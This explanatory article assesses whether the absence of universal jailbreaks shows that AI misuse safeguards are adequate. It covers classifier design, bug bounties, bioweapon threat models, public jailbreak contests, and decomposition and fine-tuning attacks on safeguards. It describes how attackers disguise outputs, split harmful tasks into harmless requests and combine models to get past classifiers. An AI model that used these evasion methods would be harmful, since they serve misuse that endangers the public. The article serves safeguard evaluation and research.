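# The absence of universal jailbreaks as a test of whether AI misuse safeguards are adequate

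## What a universal jailbreak is

A universal jailbreak is a single way of prompting an AI system that gets it to answer most or all of the dangerous questions in a field, such as the production of biological weapons, that its developer wants it to refuse. An ordinary jailbreak is any way of prompting that gets help the safeguards are meant to block, even if it works on only one question. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both pay outside researchers to find universal jailbreaks. Anthropic also cites their absence when it defends a model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a reply to a June 2026 order, the company pointed out that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for that model, but conceded that someone would probably find one eventually.

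### The safeguards and the people who test them

Developers usually put several layers of protection between a user and a dangerous answer. The innermost is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Refusal training alone is easy to defeat. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that introduced the company's next layer, reports that successful jailbreaks can be as simple as a very long prompt or erratic capital letters.

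That next layer consists of classifiers, separate AI models that check the text going in and coming out and block what they judge harmful. Anthropic starts from a written list of allowed and forbidden content (recipes for mustard pass, recipes for mustard gas do not). A Claude model uses the list to write many example prompts and answers, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the post, describes an output classifier that estimates, after each new word fragment, how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. Attackers later got past this design by having the model disguise its answers so that they looked harmless to a classifier that never saw the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*,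 therefore built a classifier that judges question and answer together. To save money, their system first screens every exchange with a check on the model's own internal activity, which takes very little compute, and passes about 5.5% of exchanges on to the larger classifier.

The remaining layers deal with people more than with text. Account monitoring means reviewing past traffic for patterns of misuse, such as a user who repeatedly triggers the classifiers. Anthropic keeps customer data on Fable 5 for 30 days, partly for this purpose. Vetted access means giving a less protected product only to customers the developer trusts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and that Anthropic released it only to a small number of partners who do defensive security work. A jailbreak defeats the refusal training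 and the classifiers but not necessarily the monitoring, so an attacker can get an answer and still lose the account a day later.

Developers look for weaknesses by red teaming, in which people or programs attack the system on the owner's behalf. A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak concerning biological threats, and OpenAI (2026) raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July.

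What testers should look for depends on the threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. Sharma and colleagues consider a non-expert who wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, cannot check scientific claims alone, and needs guidance at many steps. The danger is uplift, meaning how much more such a person can do with the AI system than with other available tools.

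### Where the word came from

"Universal" came into this field from computer vision. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether one faint pattern, added to any photograph, could make an image classifier mislabel it. Researchers already knew how to disturb pictures one at a time, but every new picture needed its own calculation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a pattern *v* universal if it stays below a set size and satisfies

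P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

where *x* is a natural image drawn at random, *k(x)* is the label the classifier gives it, and δ is the share of images on which the pattern may fail. Their patterns, nearly invisible to a human viewer, changed the label on between 77.8% and 93.7% of unseen images, depending on the network. So "universal" did not mean "all", even at the start. The definition has an allowance for failure built in.

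*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to text. Its triggers are short strings of words that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text they are added to. They cut a model's accuracy on part of a standard inference test from 89.94% to 0.55%, and made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce racist text in contexts unrelated to race.

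Later work targeted chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated search for a single string that would make a model comply with any harmful request it was added to. The search was run on small open models, but the resulting prompts also worked on commercial systems to which the researchers had no direct access, succeeding up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2, and 2.1% on Claude. "Universal" described the goal of finding a string that works with every instruction, and the attack fell well short of that goal on Claude.

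Sharma and colleagues substantially changed the term when they applied it to misuse safeguards. A universal jailbreak became a prompting approach, possibly an automated one, instead of a fixed string, and it has to work on the questions of one domain instead of on every instruction. They also require the system to provide "highly-detailed and specific harmful information", whereas Zou and colleagues tried to get the model to begin its reply with a yes, on the theory that the rest would follow. A jailbreak that produces a vague or muddled answer to every question in the domain doesn't meet Sharma and colleagues' definition.

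### The definitions now in use

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules or descriptions that define, more or less exactly, what counts as universal. The two companies' definitions differ, and Anthropic's also differ from one another. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) has the most exact wording.

| Source | How much one method must unblock | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 | The "vast majority of queries in a specific domain" | Reliable; answers highly detailed and specific |
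| Cunningham and colleagues, January 2026 | "a majority of target queries" in a domain | Consistent |
| Anthropic, rule of its first bounty for the classifiers, 2025 | Every one of ten listed questions | A detailed answer to each |
| Anthropic, bounty page, March 2026 | Any question: it works "regardless of the input prompt" | Reliable; the size of the reward depends on detail and accuracy |
| Anthropic, post on Fable 5, June 2026 | "an entire class of harmful behaviors" | None |
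| OpenAI, GPT-5 biology bounty, September 2025 | Every one of ten listed questions | One prompt, in a fresh chat, without setting off moderation |

Suppose a tester finds a method that gets detailed answers to nine of the ten listed questions (δ = 0.1 in the 2016 notation). Under the definition of Sharma and colleagues, this is a universal jailbreak, because nine in ten is a vast majority on any ordinary reading. Under Anthropic's bounty rule it is not, because the method failed on one question, and it would not have won OpenAI's main prize either. The difference matters most when testers find no universal jailbreak, because a developer can more easily report that result if failing on one question is enough to disqualify an attack.

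Cunningham and colleagues use two definitions of "universal" in the same paper. In a footnote they restate the "majority" wording from Sharma and colleagues, but in their results they call an attack "universal" only if it got answers to all eight of their questions. They call attacks that got answers to more than five "high-risk vulnerabilities", and red teamers found one in the final system. Since six of eight is a majority, that attack seems to be a universal jailbreak under the footnote's definition, although the system had none under the definition used in the results.

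If a jailbreak must work on every listed question to count as universal, a shorter list is easier to clear. A method that works on any given question 90% of the time would clear a list of ten about 35% of the time and a list of five about 59% of the time, if the questions were independent. OpenAI used ten questions in its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and its GPT-5 bounty, and five in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*. Other things equal, the shorter list is the tougher test of the safeguards, but the lists may well differ in difficulty, and outsiders cannot see how hard the questions are. OpenAI and Anthropic both bind participants to confidentiality, and Anthropic's terms expressly cover the question set.

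The bounty rule, by contrast, is too lenient about the quality of answers. Sharma and colleagues had a model without safeguards answer each question several times and made a checklist of the key information in its answers. A grading model then counted how much of the checklist appeared in the tester's answer. The answer counted as jailbroken if it scored at least half of the unguarded model's average, so if the unguarded answers averaged ten points, five were enough. Yet the same paper's definition of a universal jailbreak describes attacks that "effectively convert models into variants without any safeguards". An attack that got the model to answer all ten questions in half the detail would pass the bounty's test but fall well short of that description.

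Another difficulty is deciding whether ten successes came from one method. OpenAI made the distinction by counting prompts, offering $25,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with a single prompt and $10,000 to the first to do it with several. Anthropic refers to techniques and strategies, so it has to judge whether the successes share one. When it opened a version of its classifiers to the public in February 2025, four participants got through all eight questions, and Anthropic accepted only one of the four methods as universal. It called another borderline, partly because the participant had to rework it substantially for some of the questions.

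OpenAI has a condition about moderation that Anthropic's definitions lack. It brings part of the detection layer into the definition, so an attack that extracts every answer but triggers moderation doesn't count as a universal jailbreak for OpenAI. That seems reasonable if the aim is to measure the whole system, but it makes the two companies' results hard to compare.

The last two Anthropic wordings are looser. No jailbreak could literally work "regardless of the input prompt", and later on the same page Anthropic writes of "a wide range of queries", which is closer to what the programme can test. The Fable 5 post concerns cybersecurity, where the model carries out tasks such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic refers there to behaviours instead of questions. It contrasts the universal jailbreak with the narrow harmful jailbreak, which unblocks one specific dangerous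 behaviour, and with the minor jailbreak, which only unblocks requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic does not specify in the post how many behaviours make up "an entire class". In a later draft scale for grading jailbreaks, it treats universality as a matter of degree and calls it breadth.

### The standard, and two claims it is easy to confuse with it

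Under this standard, safeguards against misuse in a field are adequate if capable testers have searched seriously and found no single method that gets detailed help from the system on most or all of that field's dangerous questions.

Having no universal jailbreaks is a far weaker standard than full robustness, which would mean that no jailbreak works at all. A model can have any number of narrow jailbreaks and still meet the weaker standard. Anthropic does not claim full robustness for any model. In 2025 it wrote that it knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production, and in the Fable 5 post it called full robustness "probably impossible".

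A claim that no universal jailbreak has been found also differs from a claim about the share of attacks that safeguards block. Anthropic has published a figure for that share too, from an automated test on ten questions about chemical weapons. Its researchers generated 10,000 jailbreaking prompts by combining known techniques with new ones, including attacks designed to slip past classifiers, and discarded prompts that failed to get a harmful answer even from an unguarded model. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had only its refusal training, and 4.4% of the time when classifiers were added to the same model. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

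The drop from 86% to 4.4% is large, and it is good evidence that the classifiers do something refusal training does not. But the success rate is a flawed measure of what an attacker faces, because it depends on the mix of prompts the testers chose to generate. It also doesn't show how the successes are spread. On 10,000 prompts, 4.4% is about 440 successful attempts. If these come from different tricks that each work on a single question, an attacker with a long list of questions has to start the search again for each one. If many of them come from one technique that works on all ten questions, the system has a universal jailbreak, and an attacker who knows the technique will succeed nearly every time despite the low average. Sharma and colleagues checked for this, and no single technique in the test got answers to all ten questions.

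## The case for testing for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's case for the standard begins with an attacker who wants to make a biological weapon and has some basic training in science or engineering, but is not a biologist. The company described this attacker most fully in May 2025, when it first applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the enhanced protections it puts on models that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which justifies those protections, Anthropic expects the project to take weeks to months and the attacker to need answers to dozens of questions.

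### What this attacker needs from a jailbreak

Sharma and colleagues think a model can seriously help such a person only if its answers are reliable, detailed and specific, and if it answers the vast majority of the questions that come up. They derive their definition of a universal jailbreak from these conditions.

Reliability matters because a novice attacker can't check the answers. Suppose a jailbreak produces a correct answer half the time and a plausible but wrong one the other half. An experienced biologist could discard the wrong answers, but a novice would probably discover the problem only when the work failed, and wouldn't know which answer had caused it. An unreliable jailbreak is therefore much less useful to a novice than to an expert.

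A jailbreak's breadth matters because a long project raises many separate questions, and one unanswered question may be enough to stop it. An attacker with only narrow jailbreaks would need a new one for each question, and might run out of skill or patience, or lose the account, before finishing. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that multiplies the attacker's chances of success at each step, so a modest shortfall in each answer greatly reduces the chance of completing the project.

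Detail matters because general knowledge about pathogens is already in textbooks. A model that repeats it gives an attacker little extra help, even if the attacker had to break the safeguards to get it.

Anthropic has some experimental support for the point about detail. It asked 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience to spend up to 16 hours each planning how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight could use only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied a jailbreak devised by an expert red teamer. Anthropic reports that the group with the unguarded model wrote significantly better plans than everyone else, and that the jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-only group, even though the jailbreak group had an extra day because of technical problems. With eight people per group, the trial could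 easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade a model's answers as much.

Jailbreaks can make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss for two attacks by giving Claude Opus 4 a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The model got 74.2% right when asked normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Because the loss varies so much between attacks, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

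An attack best fits this person's needs if it works consistently, covers nearly every question, and leaves the answers about as good as an unguarded model's. Anthropic calls this a "highly effective universal jailbreak". It treats universality and effectiveness as matters of degree, so an attack gives more uplift the closer it comes to the ideal. In *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post for general readers, Anthropic also says it focuses on universal jailbreaks because they pose the greatest risk of enabling real-world harm.

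This case depends on a judgment about how weapons projects proceed, and outsiders can examine only part of the basis for it. Anthropic consulted Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a workshop of experts organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But it keeps the details of its threat models internal, including why it chose "dozens" of questions rather than five or five hundred.

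### Why publicly known jailbreaks come first

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, commits the company to making dangerous models "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" them. Anthropic takes this to mean that it must identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. When it made the commitment, universal jailbreaks that defeated the refusal training on most models were widely available, and an attacker with no talent for prompting could copy one. Anthropic considered this by far the clearest route to catastrophic misuse, so it set out to block it first.

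Anthropic estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak for its protected models would "generally be available for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". It counts a jailbreak as publicly known if an ordinary internet search would turn it up.

Anthropic had several reasons to expect universal jailbreaks to be scarce. Intensive testing had found very few that worked against the classifiers, and all of them seemed to degrade the model's answers. Anthropic also expected fewer people to look for them. The classifiers cover few topics, so people who jailbreak chatbots for other purposes don't need to beat them, and scientists whose legitimate work they block can apply for an exemption.

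The other reasons concern how fast Anthropic could respond. It expected to hear of new jailbreaks through its bounty programme, its own testers, and contractors who watch public forums and black markets. To test how fast it could then repair the classifiers, it split about 16,000 prompts from a past red-teaming exercise by date, had language models write variations on the earlier attacks, and trained a classifier on the variations. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Producing the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. The result is encouraging, but the earlier and later attacks came from the same exercise and probably had much in common. Anthropic allows weeks to months to respond to an attack that exposes a basic flaw in the design.

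Anthropic gives these reasons for the figure but no calculation, and the figure is more permissive than it sounds. If a typical repair took two days, one day in every five to ten would mean a new public jailbreak every ten to twenty days. An attacker stuck on a step could wait a few days for the next jailbreak, ask their accumulated questions and carry on, a small delay in a project that lasts months. They would have to notice each jailbreak before Anthropic repaired it, and might get worse answers than an unguarded model would give. Still, at the upper end of the estimate, the safeguards would mostly delay this attacker rather than stop them.

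So the argument depends largely on the words "or less", and the early record fits them. Anthropic reported in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since the launch in May 2025, though repairing the ones that testers reported privately had taken longer than it hoped. Anthropic thinks it would very likely notice if public jailbreaks became far more frequent than it expected, and could then consider costlier defences.

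### Other ways to get the same help

Anthropic lists several other ways an attacker could get sustained help and explains why it considers each less likely. Its explanations vary in strength, and some changed between the two reports.

An attacker could find a universal jailbreak alone and keep it secret. In 2025 Anthropic thought this unlikely, because the attacker would have to find it well before anyone else did, and many people are looking. Its bounty then paid up to $26,000, which it estimated was about $520 an hour for a skilled tester who needed 50 hours. Once a tester reports a weakness, Anthropic can start to repair it. By February 2026 Anthropic was calling secret discovery by a lone attacker "plausible". It argued instead that even extensive testing turns up few universal jailbreaks, that most of them seem to make the model's answers worse, and that many exploit overlapping weaknesses,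 so repairing one may also close others that nobody has reported. The newer argument is better because the original assumed that other people would find a jailbreak before a lone attacker did. A secret attacker and a paid tester may well look in different places, and somebody who knows no biology may still be very good at writing prompts.

Anthropic thinks it unlikely that an attacker could buy a jailbreak on the black market, because several things would all have to happen. Someone would have to find the jailbreak before the testers did, then sell it only to people who would neither reveal it nor claim the bounty. The attacker would have to be one of those few buyers and be willing to risk getting caught. Anthropic's contractors look for such sales, and the company would consider raising its bounty if jailbreaks turned out to be worth more elsewhere. It admits that if the contractors find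 nothing, they may have failed to get into the places where sellers meet.

An attacker could also get access to a model without classifiers. Anthropic exempts some customers whose legitimate work the classifiers would block, and an attacker might pose as one or steal one's credentials. To prevent this, the company vets customers, sets security requirements and monitors for leaked credentials. In 2025 it called this route unlikely, and in February 2026 "unlikely, though not implausible". By then one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, a few hundred other people had them, and Anthropic expected to grant more. It also offers its models without classifiers to users with security clearances on classified US government networks.

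The most serious failure so far involved a kind of access that was not on the list. Anthropic disclosed it in an August 2026 risk report, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. An internal setting had turned off both blocking and logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had hired and screened them, many without checks that could have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with one of its own models, had staff read the ones it couldn't otherwise explain, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But it raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" and wrote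 that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

In 2025 Anthropic wrote that if its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful questions as a result, it would treat this as similar to a period when a universal jailbreak was available, "although worse". For eleven months, tens of thousands of people were potentially in the position that the standard exists to prevent, and no amount of jailbreak testing on the public product would have revealed it. The episode doesn't refute the argument for testing, since nobody needed a jailbreak to exploit the gap, but it is a reason not to treat a clean test result as evidence about the safeguards as a whole.

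An attacker who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it without any classifiers. Anthropic thinks most attackers could not steal the weights, though in February 2026 it made exceptions for sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers. The lone novice it is mainly worried about is neither, but could benefit if a more capable thief released a copy. Anthropic considers that unlikely too, because the thief would have to make the model generally available without the company finding out and shutting it down. The company's ability to detect and stop a release seems a weaker safeguard than the difficulty of theft, because a file is hard to withdraw once people have copied it.

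Finally, an attacker might split a dangerous task into harmless-looking requests, a tactic called decomposition that needs no jailbreak of the usual sort. Anthropic called this route unlikely in 2025 because it had designed its classifiers to block attempts to get harmful help through benign questions, and in February 2026 because it had designed them to "limit the effectiveness" of such tactics. Neither report gives test results for this route, though this is the published reason that most needs them. The February list also has an entry that Anthropic blacked out entirely.

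### Why not require that no jailbreak works

Anthropic rejects two stricter readings of its own policy, one requiring protection against every path to harm, however unlikely, and the other requiring safeguards that work every time. It argues that the policy also requires it to find and repair jailbreaks promptly, which would make little sense if there were never supposed to be any. It also argues that the measures needed would impose burdens far greater than their benefits and might take effort away from reducing other risks.

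The practical argument is that no developer could meet the stricter standard of ruling out every jailbreak before release, because attackers, as Cunningham and colleagues note, typically find ways round defences that used to work. A developer held to that standard could not release a model capable of serious science, or would have to make its models refuse so much that ordinary users would leave.

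A developer that uses classifiers has to choose the threshold at which they block. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent questions. Anthropic heavily emphasized robustness in its 2024 prototype, which outsiders attacked in the company's first bounty for the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues report that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat site. Few people would keep using a product that refused so often. The prototype could still be jailbroken. For each of the ten test questions, at least four reports included an answer with half the detail of an unguarded model's, though no single report did so for all ten. This is the best evidence in the argument, because it shows that a developer can accept a very high refusal rate and still fall short of full robustness.

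Refusals and added computation have since dropped a great deal. Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifiers with a much longer list of permitted content and reduced refusals for the same field to about 1.74% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues tested their newest system on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, scoring requests without blocking them. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, and it added only about 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation of classifiers had.

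The 44% and 0.05% refusal rates come from systems that guarded different models, so the comparison is rough, but a difference that large complicates Anthropic's argument. Testers found no method that got either system to answer every question. If refusals can fall nearly nine-hundred-fold without any obvious loss of protection, then the refusal rate needed for robustness isn't fixed, and a critic could reasonably ask Anthropic to accept some more refusals to block narrower attacks.

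The average rate of wrongly blocked requests doesn't show which users are affected most. These classifiers will almost never block someone asking for a recipe, but they may often block a working biologist. When Anthropic tested its method for quickly repairing jailbreaks, the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions that the classifier blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thinks that more examples of harmless biology in the training data could reverse this. Until that happens, each quick repair may make the model a little less useful to the scientists Anthropic most wants to serve, and a duty to repair every jailbreak would multiply the effect. This is a sound reason to prioritize some jailbreaks over others, but whether universality is the right criterion depends on the threat model.

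### What Anthropic concedes about short sessions

By Anthropic's own account, the weakest part of that threat model is the assumption about how long the attacker needs the model. A non-expert might draw up a detailed plan in a single session and then carry it out alone. In 2025 the company "provisionally excluded" such threats from its main analysis. In February 2026 it wrote that it was "not in a position to have a confident view" on whether a short session could give meaningful uplift. It expects someone with months to spend to gain far more from continuing advice. This is plausible because a person whose experiment fails in the sixth week has a question they could not have thought of in the first.

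If that expectation is wrong, the priority on universal jailbreaks is much less justified. An attacker who needs only one good session could use a jailbreak that works for a single afternoon, and a public jailbreak available one day in ten would be enough. Anthropic argues that its safeguards would still help, because the classifiers aim to block brief requests as well as long projects, and many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. It accepts that it would be less confident in the safeguards, and that they protect less well against weapons other than those it built the classifiers around.

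Anthropic's own experiments give some reason to take the short session seriously. To help judge how dangerous a model is, it gives novices two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without an unguarded model, which resembles the case it set aside. In the Claude Opus 4 trial, people with the model scored 63% on average, against 25% for people with only the internet. Two days is longer than one session, every plan contained errors that would have caused it to fail, and even a good plan leaves most of the work of making a weapon undone. Still, the trial shows a large gain from two days' access, and Anthropic treats such gains as evidence of danger when it decides which models need protection. It has promised to watch for changes in how long an attacker would need access, and to investigate within 30 days if it learns of one that could undermine its argument.

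The argument applies most clearly to biology. In the February report, Anthropic gives priority to pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It considers chemical weapons less likely to cause a catastrophe of that size, because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks and the authorities could detect some of them in time. Anthropic has since cited the absence of universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity too, where the conditions for uplift look rather different. Someone who asks a model for a way into a computer system can often run the result and see whether it works, so a jailbreak's unreliability hinders them much less than it would hinder a novice working with a virus.

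## The case that attackers can do harm without a universal jailbreak

When testers find no universal jailbreak, they learn that no single method they tried makes the model comply with every harmful request. The main objection to the standard is that an attacker may be able to use several methods, or may need help with only some requests. A persistent jailbreaker could find a separate trick for each question. Someone using decomposition would ask only harmless-looking questions and combine the answers afterwards. An expert might be stuck on only one or two points. In a cyberattack, a single output can itself be the harm, as when a model writes a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

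Anthropic conceded part of this case when it first applied ASL-3, announcing that the new measures focused on extended, end-to-end weapons work and did not aim "to defend against non-universal jailbreaks". The disagreement is therefore about how much harm attackers could do with non-universal jailbreaks, and whether other safeguards would stop them.

### Breaking eight questions one at a time

The best evidence about persistent jailbreakers comes from Anthropic's public demo. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Sharma and colleagues invited anyone to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader passed an answer if it shared enough detail with an unguarded model's answer. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work, or roughly eleven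 hours per participant. On the third day, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to pass them with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days of Anthropic's contest, but four entrants did in the last two. A team of two, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, used a method that Anthropic judged universal. Hunter Senft-Grupp's method was borderline because it needed real changes for some questions and, for the last one, a prompt that already contained parts of the answer. Valen Tagliabue, who finished first, and Andres Aldana got detailed answers to all eight questions with methods that did not meet the contest's criteria for universality. Anthropic paid both prizes and rewarded the other two entrants, for a total of $55,000.

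Tagliabue and Aldana each got every answer that Anthropic had challenged people to get, yet neither result would count against safeguards judged only by whether a universal jailbreak exists. If the winning team had not taken part and Anthropic had ruled that Senft-Grupp's jailbreak was not universal, the company could have truthfully reported that 339 people had looked for a universal jailbreak and found none. Similarly, testers in the 2024 bounty had between them got answers to all ten questions, but no single report covered them all.

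Senft-Grupp's result is more favorable to Anthropic. An attacker who has to supply parts of an answer already knows them, so a passing grade can overstate how much the model contributed.

How much the two non-universal passes matter depends on how the work grows with the number of questions, since someone without a universal jailbreak has to start again on each question. Two skilled people got through eight questions this way within a week. At the same rate, a project with fifty questions would take about six times as long. That is a lot of work, but it doesn't look prohibitive for someone who expects to spend months. The rate might also improve with practice. All this is guesswork, because the published totals don't separate out the finishers' hours.

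Anthropic replies that the demo was easier than a real attack. The grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, but a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live product, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers against the methods those users had found.

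The point about live monitoring seems the stronger one against a persistent jailbreaker, who will fail many times. Participants averaged nearly 900 chat interactions each, and an ordinary account that sent that many attempts at chemical weapons questions should stand out. An attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts, but that takes more effort and care. The point about feedback holds for a novice but is much weaker for a trained chemist, who can often tell a good answer from a bad one by reading it.

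### One missing answer

The trained chemist is also the person least likely to need all eight answers. Anthropic's chart of the results shows 339 people passing the first question, the same as the total number of participants, so Anthropic seems to have counted only people who got at least one answer past the classifiers. For the first five days the system had no known universal jailbreak and would have met the standard, though many people were presumably getting single answers. The first question may have been the easiest, and one answer about chemical weapons is far from enough to build one. Still, the safeguards would at most have inconvenienced anyone who needed only that answer.

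Much of Anthropic's case for looking at universal jailbreaks doesn't apply to experts, who can weed out wrong answers and already know most of the subject. They need only the details, which a narrow jailbreak can supply.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report considers expert attackers separately. One threat model covers individuals or small groups with limited resources, and another covers moderately resourced teams, including ones with expert backing, that might create new biological or chemical weapons. Against the first group, the report lists the classifiers, the bounty and the rest of ASL-3. Against the second, it lists only continued monitoring of what Anthropic's models can do, because Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give such teams meaningful uplift. Anthropic rated the risk from these teams low "but with substantial uncertainty", which is less confident than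 its "very low but not negligible" rating for the first group. So for the most skilled attackers, Anthropic was relying mainly on the model's limits, and that argument will weaken as models improve.

The best defense of Anthropic is that its classifiers aim to block single requests as well as long projects, so an expert has to get past them too. Its bounty also pays smaller rewards for narrower jailbreaks, which gives it a chance to learn about and fix them. But failing to find a universal jailbreak is weak evidence of how well these protections work, because testers could find none in a system that lets through one well-chosen question in five. Whether one or two answers could ever give an expert what they need to finish a biological weapon is a separate question about weapons work.

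### Splitting a task into harmless requests

Decomposition poses a different problem, because an attacker who splits a harmful task into parts may never send a request that any safeguard ought to refuse. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an attacker with access to two models, a highly capable one that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that complies with them. Many harmful tasks combine difficult but harmless work with easy but harmful work, so the attacker can give the difficult work to the capable model and the easy work to the weaker one.

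Jones and colleagues tested combining models on 300 examples in which the attacker wanted a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone never produced one, and Llama 2 70B, an open model, did so at most 3.3% of the time. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. The gain was smaller for some pairs (Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude), and the researchers used GPT-4 to mark the results and Claude to write the problems. But the gaps are large enough that marking errors probably don't explain them. The researchers conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can enable harm without ever producing a malicious output. If so, testers could miss this weakness no matter how long they search for jailbreaks.

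Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, give the problem a formal statement. They call an attacker who tries to force a forbidden output a security adversary, and one who tries to work out forbidden knowledge from permitted outputs an inferential adversary. A search for universal jailbreaks concerns only security adversaries. To measure what an inferential adversary gains, they ask how much the model's answers raise the attacker's confidence in the right answer to a forbidden question. If the attacker gives the right answer probability *p* beforehand and *q* afterwards, the leakage is

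q × log(q / p)

If the attacker's confidence rises from 0.25 to 0.9, the leakage is about 1.15, using natural logarithms. A rise from 0.01 to 0.036 is proportionally the same, but the leakage is only about 0.05 because the attacker still has little idea of the answer.

Glukhov and colleagues compared decomposition with PAIR, an established automated jailbreaking method, on multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged. With Mistral 7B as the attacker's own model, decomposition leaked more about biology (0.95 against 0.43) and set off the filter about a third as often. Its advantage on chemistry was not statistically significant. They also proved that any defence that strictly limits this kind of leakage must make the model less useful to honest people, because they want the same facts as attackers.

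Picking the right answer from a list is much easier than planning an experiment, and weak open models can already solve most existing multiple-choice tests, according to Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They therefore built a harder test. From 4,800 generated questions, they kept those on which several capable, unguarded models agreed, which Claude refused, and which weak models usually got wrong. This left fifty biology questions. The table shows the percentage answered correctly when they asked directly, when they used the best of four ordinary jailbreaks, and when they used the better of two versions of decomposition.

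| Target model | Asked directly | Best ordinary jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |

GPT-5 resisted ordinary jailbreaks far better than the other models did, but decomposition still produced correct answers to about half the questions. A tester who tried only the jailbreaks would have rated GPT-5 by far the safest model in the table. On the two Claude models, released before Anthropic applied ASL-3, decomposition worked about as well as the best jailbreak.

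But half is not a very good score for a novice, who couldn't tell the wrong answers from the right ones, and Anthropic's argument centres on novices. Brown and colleagues also found that splitting up a question made the result worse when the model was willing to answer it outright. So decomposition loses some of the model's ability, as many jailbreaks do. This defends Anthropic's priorities better than its own brief statement that it designed its classifiers to limit such tactics.

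Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested the idea on the same eight chemical weapons tasks that Sharma and colleagues had used. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. Instead of combining a safeguarded model's harmless answers by hand, they used them to train an open model. Their measure is the share of the gap that the training closes:

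(trained model − original open model) / (unrestricted strong model − original open model)

If the open model scored 2 and the strong one 4, a trained model that scored 2.8 would have closed 40% of the gap. The researchers closed 39% of it with Llama 3.3 70B as the open model and a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong one. More training data and a more capable source model both increased the gain. The marking agreed with human chemical weapons experts on 88% of paired comparisons, which makes it reasonably trustworthy.

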